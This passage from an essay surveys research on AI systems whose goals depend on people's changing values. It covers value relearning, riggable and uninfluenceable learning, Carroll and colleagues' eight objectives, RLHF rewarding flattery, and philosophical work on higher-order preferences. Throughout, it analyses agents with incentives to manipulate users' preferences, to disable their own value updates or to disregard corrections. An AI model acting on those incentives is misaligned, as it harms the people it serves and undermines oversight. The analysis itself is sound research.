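Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. Each day, for example, it could score the whole future by the values people hold that day. It could not raise Monday's score by planning to change someone's values on Tuesday, because Monday's score would use the values that person held on Monday. If Daniel came to love jazz, the agent would soon learn this and start finding him concerts.

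An agent that scores the future by present values may have a goal now that conflicts with its goal later. Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, explains this for an AI system that adds up how well each possible future satisfies people's preferences. If the system counts everyone who would exist in a future, it might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to satisfy. If it counts only people who exist when it makes the decision, that problem disappears, but its goal changes whenever someone is born or dies. The system would then best achieve its present goal by rewriting itself to always serve the people alive at the time of the rewrite. Dai doubts that any utilitarian would want the preferences of one arbitrary moment to shape the whole future.

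The same thing can happen with one person whose values change. Suppose an agent works for a farmer who wants to keep his fields. The agent predicts that in ten years, after much thought, the farmer will prefer woodland. If the agent updates its values then, it will plant trees, which the farmer now rates at 0.4. If it disables the update, it will keep the fields, which he now rates at 0.8. By his present values, the agent should disable the update. It could get the same result by hiding every book about woodland so that he never changed his mind. A rule meant to stop the agent from changing people can give it a reason to keep them as they are. Later work proves formally that scoring by initial values can still reward influence.

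One reply to Dai's post says that only a badly written program would rewrite itself this way. A goal that changes over time differs from one fixed at the start, so a system that had the changing goal would not count the rewrite as an improvement. This is right if the goal is to satisfy, at each time, the values people have at that time. But a system with that goal is maximising R_t(S_t) again, and can raise its score by changing what people want. The farmer's agent would have no reason to hide the books, but it might have a reason to make him like whatever was cheapest to grow.

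The agent could also ignore future updates, as the agent that walks past the user in the grid does. It would then have no motive to disable them or to hide books, but it would also make no allowance for the farmer changing his mind. If cutting down his last old trees made the fields slightly better by his present values, the agent would cut them down, although it could have predicted that he would miss them.

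Hibbard knew that an agent might try to stop its own updates. The eighth chapter of his book proposes an agent that learns from experience how well past actions turned out, as judged by people's values just before each action. The agent is meant to learn this updating as part of its goal, so that it has less reason to prevent updates. Hibbard also adds a filter to discourage the agent from altering people. The filter compares how people as they were before an action and as they are later rate the same events. If the later people rate them more highly, the agent gives the action a value of zero. The strictest version applies this rule if the rating is higher at any later time, while two looser versions use the average difference or its trend.

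The filter would catch the implant, because the serene woman rates her quiet afternoons far higher than the composer would have. It would also catch an agent that introduced Daniel to jazz and left him to decide for himself, since he too would rate his evenings more highly than before. The comparison measures how much people's ratings have risen but not what caused the rise, so it can't separate legitimate value change from manipulation. Hibbard doesn't prove that his agent would keep to its intended design as it developed, and proposes estimating and reducing the chance of failure.

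### Learning that an agent cannot steer

Another approach treats a person's values as a fact that the agent doesn't yet know. The agent can then plan to learn more about them, which a current-value agent has no particular reason to do. *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to explain that an agent that learns values has to judge its actions by the reward function it will have after learning. This is reasonable as long as the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about the person's values, and not the values themselves.

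Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent may tamper with the evidence about values so that it points to ones that are easier to satisfy. They compare honest learning to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your opinion about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of his eyes has, like the tampering agent, arranged his conclusion in advance.

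Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this thought into two conditions. A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does changes the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaging over the possibilities. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. In symbols, for every reward function R,

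P(R given the history) = the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P(R given w) × P(w given the history).

The agent's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they play no part in P(R given w).

Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the child can only discover their answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. The child should ask the mother even if asking her carries a penalty of 1, since that leaves a reward of 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Because of the penalty, asking her is worse than asking the father by a banker's values and also by a doctor's.

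If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of becoming a banker whomever he asks. But when the parents disagree, his choice of parent still determines whether he becomes a banker. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that unriggable learning can go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its normal goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that makes its goal a win for the other side. The learning is unriggable because the chance that the agent will want white to win is one half whether or not it presses the switch. But it should press the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

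Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent's interference. If they tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone writes on a note and puts in an envelope during the next hour, the agent can write the note itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written had they never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note.

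An agent could treat the composer in the same way and go by the values she would have had without the agent's influence. Giving her the implant would not change those values. If she would have lost interest in music on her own after years of thought, the agent could plan for that, so it would not be limited to the values she held on the day it started work. But if she changes her mind because the agent tells her something true about calm that she would never have found out otherwise, the agent would go on acting on the opinion she would have held in ignorance. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar worry, that such an agent may disregard a correction if people would not have made it in the imagined case. They add that an agent that can't steer its learning may still have an incentive to speed it up, perhaps by forcefully interrogating people about what they want.

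Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid of twelve squares, running a standard learning algorithm 1,000 times in each set-up. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, it gave each career half the weight, so it went straight for the banker's money, expecting a score of 4.9. Its score under the correct function was −0.1. The agent that used the imagined case went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9. When each parent might give either answer, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but scored 2.45, while the agent that used the imagined case went to the mother and scored 5.0. But the experimenters had defined the mother's answer as correct by choosing a visit to her as the imagined case. Anyone who builds such an agent must also choose whose answers count.

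This work, from Schmidhuber's 2003 paper to Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, is mainly design theory. The proofs concern idealised agents, and Hibbard says that no computer in this universe could calculate his formulas exactly. The tests took place in small artificial worlds. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an important next step was still to develop practical, scalable algorithms and check them with experiments.

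A practical version would also have to let people correct it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to rule out steering have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns about values in a way it can't steer, but plans as though nobody will ever change how it learns. The agent would then have no motive to stop people from changing the learning process if it went wrong.

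## Eight ways for an AI system to count changing preferences

To stop an agent from steering what it learns about people, designers have to decide in advance whose answers count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of deciding this when an AI system can change the person it serves, and found a flaw in each.

### A model in which values can change

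Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she scores events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can now change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event may get different scores under different θ.

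This makes no difference if one policy has the highest expected total by every reward function she could come to have. If no policy does, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The composer's case is ambiguous because refusing the implant is best by her values and accepting it is best by the serene woman's.

Since θ includes beliefs, the model treats someone who has learned a fact much like someone who has changed their values. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function. But they doubt that existing methods of learning what people want can distinguish the two, because those methods detect only changes in people's evaluations.

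### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy content to a man named Bob. If it shows the content, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to or keeps his original outlook. By Bob's original values, each showing is worth −100 and each step of inaction is worth 10. By his values as a conspiracy theorist, each showing is worth 100 and each step of inaction is worth −100. The problem is ambiguous because Bob's original values always favor inaction, even when he is a conspiracy theorist, while his values as a conspiracy theorist always favor showing the content.

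Real-time scoring judges each step by the values Bob has when that step begins. Initial scoring judges every step by the values he had at the start, and final scoring by the values he has at the end. The totals below cover three steps, starting from his original outlook.

| | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the content | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Show it every time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |

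Under real-time scoring, the system should convert Bob, because two steps of enthusiasm outweigh one of disgust. With only two steps in total, it should leave him alone, since converting him would score 0 and inaction would score 20. Under final scoring, a single step is enough to justify converting him, because the converted Bob rates the showing that converted him at 100 and his objection at the time doesn't count.

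Someone might reply that the original Bob should have scored the first showing much lower because of what it leads to. If he lowered the score to −300, then over three steps real-time scoring would favour inaction. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make conversion worthwhile again, and the original Bob could lower his further. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no point at which the adjustments would stop.

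Real-time scoring can even recommend something a person would oppose however her preferences changed. Suppose a woman always prefers being left alone to being pestered, but pestering puts her in a mood where she scores everything 20 points higher. In her normal mood, she gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being pestered. In the other mood, she gives 25 and 20. Leaving her alone for three steps scores 15, while pestering her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the preference she holds in both moods. A hedonist might disagree if the extra 20 points were real pleasure, but she might only be using the scale differently.

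### The same numbers with a different story

Initial scoring gives the answer most people would want for Bob, but it is less clear that it does so in another case Carroll and colleagues describe. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or leave her alone. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she will be too tired to want them.

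The numbers are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only these numbers can't justify nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone. The formula could include more information, such as whether the content is true or whether Diana has asked for help with her habits, but someone would first have to decide that this information matters. It is also debatable whether the trainer should nudge her. She may have good reasons for wanting an evening on the couch, and the energetic Diana may be too quick to dismiss them.

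### How far ahead the system plans

Under real-time scoring, Bob was safe from a system that planned two steps ahead but not from one that planned three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two possible sets of values, a permanent change from one to the other, a finite number of states and no randomness. If the long-run average score after the change can exceed the best average without it by some fixed margin, then every policy that is optimal under real-time scoring will change the person, provided that the system plans far enough ahead.

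The proof works because changing someone causes a limited loss, while the gain grows with each day the system plans ahead. Suppose the composer rates each day without the implant at 0.7 and the day of the operation at −1,000, and the serene woman rates each of her days at 0.9. The implant gains 0.2 a day, which outweighs the operation after about fourteen years. If the composer had rated the operation at −10,000, the gain would take about 137 years to outweigh it, which is longer than she will live. Her objection can therefore protect her in practice, but only if she rates the operation low enough.

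Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers whenever the system stops, though continued showings have the same effect.

A shorter planning horizon removes some of a system's incentives to change people and creates others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which scores highly when a user clicks on it but leaves her disillusioned with the system's later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. But a system that plans further ahead may also learn to make its users addicted, which takes many steps.

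It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It chose one recommendation at a time, but the prediction depended on what the user and the system would do afterward. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually behave as though it had planned for the whole session.

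### The eight objectives

Most of the eight objectives resemble something engineers already use or have proposed. Carroll and colleagues devised the constrained objective and the last one, ParetoUD.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
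| Initial | Those she had at the start | Can lock in her first values, or change her and leave her unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the system | Rules out helping her improve on those values, and can still change her badly |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that step, but her values must develop as they would have without the system | Rules out good influence and may permit little except inaction |
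| Myopic | Those she has now, for the next step only | Can still reward influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Initial scoring, which is close to the current-value agent's method, protects Bob only if he still has his original outlook when the system first interacts with him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, under this scoring the system should keep showing him the content, and if he recovers, it should convert him again even though he now objects. Asking Bob for his values again every month may not end this lock-in, because he will give the same answer as long as the system keeps him converted.

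Initial scoring may also lead a system to change a person's initial values. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's story of his early wish to be a poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he will come to hate the life if he becomes a poet. The assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there if it goes by his initial values, even though each further step is worth −10 by the values he has by then.

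Derek's values change in this case as a side effect of the assistant giving him what he wanted. Everitt and colleagues would not call this an incentive to influence him, because changing his values is not a means to the assistant's goal. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, which compares how his values would develop under the best policies with how they would develop if the assistant did nothing. Their definition seems more useful in Derek's case, because he will be equally miserable whether or not the assistant needed him to lose his ambition.

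Making a new plan at every step, using Derek's values at that step, would help him only partly. The assistant would still make the mistake of talking him into becoming a poet, but it would then stop encouraging him. Updating would not help Bob if he started as a conspiracy theorist, because the system would keep using the values it was maintaining.

The natural-shifts objective does not rely on Derek's initial values, but it gives the same result. Without the assistant, he would never have become a poet and so would have kept his ambition. By those values, he should be writing poetry.

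The constrained objective protects him by forbidding any policy under which his values develop differently. But it would also forbid a tutor from giving a student a love of mathematics and, if θ includes beliefs, an assistant from correcting a mistake that its user would otherwise keep making.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

ParetoUD is meant to allow good influence without anyone having to say which changes of values are legitimate. A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one such that switching to another could not raise the score under one reward function without lowering it under another. The system never has to compare how strongly the person's possible selves hold their preferences, so it doesn't need to put those preferences on the same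 scale.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor will then prefer that career to the other. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to recommend either career but gives no basis for choosing between them.

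Agreement of this kind is rare when values conflict. Every showing is 110 points worse than inaction by Bob's original values, so no policy that includes one can pass. The converted Bob would gain 200 points from each showing, but either version of Bob can veto it. For the same reason, the trainer may not nudge Diana, nobody may push Derek into poetry, and the composer's refusal would block the implant. Inaction always passes because it is exactly as good as itself, and it is the only policy that passes in any of these cases.

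ParetoUD also gives a veto to people who will never exist, because it counts every cognitive state that the system could produce, even those no one would want it to produce. A more powerful system may therefore be allowed to do less good. Suppose an upgrade made the system able to turn Taylor into someone who loved being stuck. That possible Taylor would reject both careers, so the system could no longer recommend either, even though it did not intend to use its new ability.

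The rule treats inaction as a safe default, which it may not be. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist because of what his friends send him, a system that does nothing leaves him as he is. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits only inaction, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. This is sensible for a video recommender, but a doctor who could act only when every possible future self of the patient agreed would often have to leave an addict untreated.

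### Ratings given after the fact

Carroll and colleagues argue that companies already use something like final scoring to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A rater judges an answer after reading all of it, so she judges it in the state of mind it produced, which it may have influenced by flattering her, impressing her with its confidence or keeping an awkward fact from her. If flattery raises her rating, training makes the model more likely to flatter.

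This can happen without any change in the rater's deepest values. She may only be in a better mood or have a false belief, both of which the model includes in θ. Unlike the serene woman, the flattered rater might change her rating just by being told what the answer left out.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the rater gives her verdict after the whole sequence has been affecting her, which is final scoring. If a whole answer is one step, the same training is closer to the myopic objective, because nothing beyond that answer counts. Users who rate every reply in a long conversation are closer to real-time scoring. If they rate the conversation only when it ends, the system has much longer to change how they will judge it.

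Short trials have their own bias. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) argues that companies usually collect preferences from single interactions, when AI systems that seek a relationship with the user are most appealing. Users come to like more functional systems over time, so a company that relies on first impressions could reject a system its customers would later prefer.

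### Endorsement within limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, judge an intervention by the person's values afterward but limit what a system may do to win that person's approval. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should limit that influence. They criticise ParetoUD because in practice it would often recommend inaction. In their proposal, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to several constraints.

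One constraint is that the person must endorse what happened when she looks back with the values she has at the end. More exactly, her dissatisfaction must stay below a set level, where she counts as dissatisfied if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The converted Bob would easily pass, as would the serene woman. A second constraint therefore compares the person's values at each step with those she would have had under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the system must satisfy

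Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change and B to limit its total size. Strict limits would rule out both Bob's conversion and the implant, however grateful Bob or the person with the implant was afterward.

Neither formula quite does what it is meant to do. The first limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment but not how fast she gets there, so a system could move her the full distance δ in one step. To limit speed, it would have to restrict how much the distance grows from one step to the next. The second formula keeps counting a change after it has finished. Suppose Daniel's interest in jazz would stay at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 without an AI system's suggestions, which raise it to 0.6. He is then 0.5 from the baseline every week. If B is 20, the total reaches the limit in 40 weeks, even though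 his taste has stopped changing.

The distance is also measured between average values. A system that made half of its users more radical in one direction and half in the other could leave the average unchanged and appear to have influenced nobody. Measuring each person's distance separately would avoid this.

Three further constraints deal with other harms. The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments. It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. The constraint on factual errors would help protect Bob if the conspiracy theories were false. It would also let an assistant correct its user's mistakes, as long as the effect on her values stayed within the limits.

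Much depends on choices that Kanwal and Tran leave open, including how to measure values, how strict the limits should be and which baseline to use. They suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Because limits on distance don't depend on consent, they would apply equally to the implant the composer asked for and the one she refused.

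### How steady people's answers are

All these objectives assume that a system can tell when someone's values have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady moral choices are by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each participant made 60 choices per session. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

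Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. Depending on the comparison, their answers differed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

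They then divided people by how steady their answers were and how steady their models were. By both measures, 147 people were relatively steady and 153 were relatively unsteady. AI models' error rates in predicting people's choices were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group, and the gap was largest for models trained on a single person's answers. Some of this error is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that a person gives only four times in five. But for the unsteady group, predictions also tended to get worse with time after training, which suggests that some of these people really were changing how they decided.

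The steadier participants gradually relied on fewer features of the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or become tired and stopped reading the rest. A system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Their participants were laypeople answering hypothetical questions over a few days, and no system was trying to influence them. The study therefore gives little idea of how much people's values change over years of using an AI system.

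Broader preferences may be steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI system should behave, and 488 of them (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers may have encouraged them to agree, and people who want honest and polite replies in general can still disagree about many particular cases. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every inconsistent choice as a change of values.

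### What happens after people use a system

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a system changes what people want from it. In two experiments, they asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their choice. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference appeared whether people had first chosen the chatbot or the stranger.

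About two thirds of the participants had preferred the chatbot at the start, so the conversations with strangers seem to have moved people further than the conversations with chatbots did. This doesn't look like a case of a chatbot winning people over. People who talked to the chatbot also found it more supportive than they had expected, so they may have learned something about chatbots, as someone learns what pineapple tastes like, without coming to care about anything new.

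Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The participants' preferences shifted toward AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. A month of personal conversation gives someone time to become attached as well as informed, and the shift alone doesn't show which happened.

A company that counted returning users as satisfied would treat both as success. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that repeated choices may partly reflect earlier exposure, and that a user's next request to an assistant may partly reflect its previous replies. To measure this influence, a company would need to compare its users with similar people who had not used the assistant. The natural-shifts objective and Kanwal and Tran's limits also require this baseline.

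## Rules that combine the two verdicts

Under ParetoUD, an intervention can be ruled out on the basis of any set of values that a system could produce in a person. Someone deciding about an intervention for herself usually has only two sets to consider, the values she holds now and the values she expects to hold afterward. She could require the intervention to be acceptable under both, or ask which values she now wants to acquire. She could also keep a record of her earlier values to compare with the later ones.

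### Requiring both to approve

One rule allows an intervention only if the earlier verdict and the predicted later verdict both favour it. The implant fails because the composer refuses it. The drug that would deepen her music also fails because, although she wants it now, she would later be sorry she took it. An ordinary knee operation passes because both verdicts favour it.

If a rule requires both approvals, only the earlier verdict can block a self-endorsing intervention, because its later approval is certain. Suppose each verdict is right 80% of the time and the two err independently. A bad intervention then gets both approvals only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the intervention guarantees later approval, a bad one passes 20% of the time, the same as if only the earlier verdict counted. The rule protects someone who refuses, but it gives no extra protection to someone who agrees by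 mistake. When later approval isn't guaranteed, requiring it also blocks more good interventions, which pass only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) instead of 80%.

The rule can also forbid every option. Bykvist's man can marry or stay single, but he will regret whichever he chooses, so neither option will have his later approval. If staying single counts as doing nothing, and therefore needs no approval, the rule requires him to stay single, but only because of how his options are labelled.

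More seriously, the rule blocks changes that a person would be right to welcome. A father who grew up believing that affection makes men weak might be offered therapy that would leave him caring much less about looking strong and much more about his children. He fears the therapy because he believes it works. Afterward he would be glad of the change, and he could say why, since his daughter would have started to confide in him. But he refuses as firmly as the composer does, so the rule treats their refusals alike.

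Fekete objects that an absolute veto for the earlier self would rule out transformations that people deliberately seek. This objection makes more sense if the person's earlier values must approve of everything that follows from the change, not just the change she seeks. Someone who asks for relief from anxiety may later stop valuing the caution that her anxiety supported, which may be a loss by the values she had when she asked. Fekete's comparison with a toddler is more persuasive. A toddler with a veto might never agree to grow up, because she can't judge whether raising a family or pursuing a difficult vocation makes an adult life worth living. She lacks some of the capacities needed to appreciate why the facts matter.

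### What a person wants to become

The father may refuse therapy and still wish he were a warmer man. This wish is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or acquire. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such attitudes central to his account of what a person is. He contrasted an addict who wants to be rid of his craving with one he called a wanton, who has no view about whether the craving should move him to act.

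Consulting higher-order preferences can distinguish the father from the composer. If the father wishes he didn't mind looking weak, therapy would give him preferences he already wants to have. The composer is content to need to write music and doesn't want to lose that need. However, if the father is proud of being hard, his higher-order preferences support his refusal of therapy, and he stays as he is.

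The economist David George used the same idea to criticise markets. *Preference Pollution* (2001) argues that markets fail to account for people's desires about their desires, and that this can be shown using the standard economic definition of efficiency. *Unpreferred Preferences* (2001) attributes this failure to the lack of recognised property rights in a person's preferences. If a confectioner's advertisements give a man a craving he would rather not have, the confectioner does not have to compensate him. Markets therefore change people's preferences for the worse too often and for the better too rarely, by those people's own judgement.

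George also applied the idea to people who restrict their own future choices. Economists often describe such a person as a present self restricting a future one. In *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences* (1998), he argues that this description justifies the restriction only when the future self's rationality is clearly compromised. Otherwise, it gives no reason to side with the present self. He asks instead whether the restriction changes the person's preferences in a way the person prefers. On this view, a man who keeps sweets out of his house is better off if he wanted to stop craving them and does.

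Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) uses higher-order preferences to help decide what a very powerful AI system should do. The system would work out what humanity would want if people were better informed, could think faster, had developed further together and "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky illustrates the last condition with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as what Fred really wants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a milder example of someone who wants green shoes banned, supposedly out of goodness, but would change his mind if he saw how bitter he was toward the people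 who wear them.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three distances between the actual person and the conclusions of this kind of reasoning. At a short distance, the person would readily agree if someone explained the conclusion to her. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. He thinks people who want to help a friend should rely only on short-distance conclusions, because they are unreliable at predicting what the friend would want and too eager to run other people's lives. By this rule, the father's friends may tell him what he would gain from therapy, but they should stop if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

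Yudkowsky suggests that the AI system should make it easier for distant future selves to prevent something than to demand it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they will attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons nobody now can understand. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the composer followed the same principle, she would listen to a later self who warned her of regret and be much slower to trust one who urged her to have the implant. This is sensible for a self-endorsing intervention, because the later self it produces will always recommend it. Later in the essay, though, Yudkowsky makes the principle optional, because demanding so much agreement might make a poor first design too hard to replace.

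A thorough enough implant would also change the composer's higher-order preferences, so the serene woman's approval of her new character would be no better evidence than her gladness. Frankfurt's theory has a related difficulty, because if a desire gets its authority from a higher-order desire, the higher-order desire needs a source of authority too, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed at first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. Satisfaction of this kind doesn't help with the implant, because it is what the surgeons are offering to produce.

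Yudkowsky would even let the method for working out people's wishes change to fit their improved wishes. He leaves open whether all reasonable starting methods would lead to much the same final one. If they wouldn't, the result would depend partly on who chose the starting method.

The obvious remedy is to consult only the higher-order preferences the composer had before anyone interfered. This protects her against a single operation, if nobody had already tampered with those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* says people agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine self-government, but the general line between influences that do and those that don't is "extremely elusive". The remedy works less well when a change comes in small steps, because her preferences before each step already include the effects of the last one.

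### Ten small steps

Suppose the composer takes a calming drug once a month, and each dose permanently removes a tenth of whatever wish to write music she has left. Each month she thinks it worth losing a tenth for the calm. After ten doses, the share of her original wish that remains is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

She has lost about 65% of it. If her doctor had offered her a single dose with that effect at the start, she would have refused. Yet every dose passed the rule that both verdicts must be favourable, because she agreed to each one beforehand and was content afterward.

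| Doses taken | Wish remaining | Latest loss, compared with the month before | Total loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 10% | 65% |

With a moving reference point, the composer compares each month with the one before, and the loss always looks the same. If she instead compared each month with a fixed starting point, and had decided at the outset to accept losing at most a fifth of her wish, she would stop after the second dose, because a third would bring the total loss to 27%. An agent that relearns people's values every day, as Hibbard proposed, has a moving reference point.

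The blogger Scott Alexander shows in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* why intending to stop may not be enough. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into an unstoppable murderer, even for $1 million. But he would accept the money for a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity. He might sensibly plan to take five such pills and then stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95% of the original's pacifism and minds a little less about losing more. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he ends up killing people.

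Alexander's solution is to choose a stopping point and a penalty for passing it, both of which Gandhi must set before he takes any pills. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The 95% Gandhi would like to move the stopping point to 90%, but the penalty is too great. The exact stopping point is arbitrary, but it has to be one that Gandhi will actually defend.

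A fixed reference point also blocks good changes that happen slowly. The father might soften without therapy. He reads to his daughter one evening because his wife is ill, finds that he enjoys it, and minds slightly less the next time another man teases him. After ten years of this, he has lost most of his concern with looking strong. He would have refused that result at the start, and a fence at 95% would have stopped him within months.

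The size of the steps doesn't distinguish the father from Gandhi, but it may help to skip the intermediate steps and ask what the last version of each man could say to the first. Readers considered such a test in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* (2013), and one imagined a later version writing to the first through a text-only channel limited to conditional statements with probabilities attached. The reader wasn't sure that even this would exclude brainwashing, and doubted that it would convince many racists that racism is wrong. A Gandhi who had lost most of his pacifism could tell the original about the money, and that killing no longer troubled him much. The father could describe what his daughter now tells him. This seems a better reason to change, but the man he used to be might dismiss it as sentimental, so a change can fail the test and still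 be an improvement.

The composer could also use a fence to pause. If the drug's effects wore off, her doctor could withhold it after two doses, wait, and ask her again. This wouldn't work if each dose had a permanent effect.

### Keeping the earlier standpoint for comparison

Fekete's paper, published in November 2026, concerns a technology that doesn't yet exist, which he calls neuroscaping. It would shape people's experiences by controlling their brain activity very precisely. Fekete is chief science officer of a company that develops technology to measure and model such activity. Engineers could treat neuroscaping as an optimisation problem, but they would still have to decide which result to prefer, even if they could perfectly predict an intervention's effects on someone.

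Fekete also does not treat the later self's judgment as final, because almost any intervention could then appear successful. People may be able to form preferences about unfamiliar experiences only by having them, so he would use the result of each step to correct both the predictions and the goal. Disagreements between earlier and later evaluations would remain open to reconsideration, and nobody could continue an intervention once the person refused it.

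The ban on overriding a refusal would stop surgeons from giving the composer an implant she had turned down, but it would not stop the monthly drug, because she never refuses a dose. Revising the goal after every step could also create another moving reference point, unless someone preserves the earlier evaluation.

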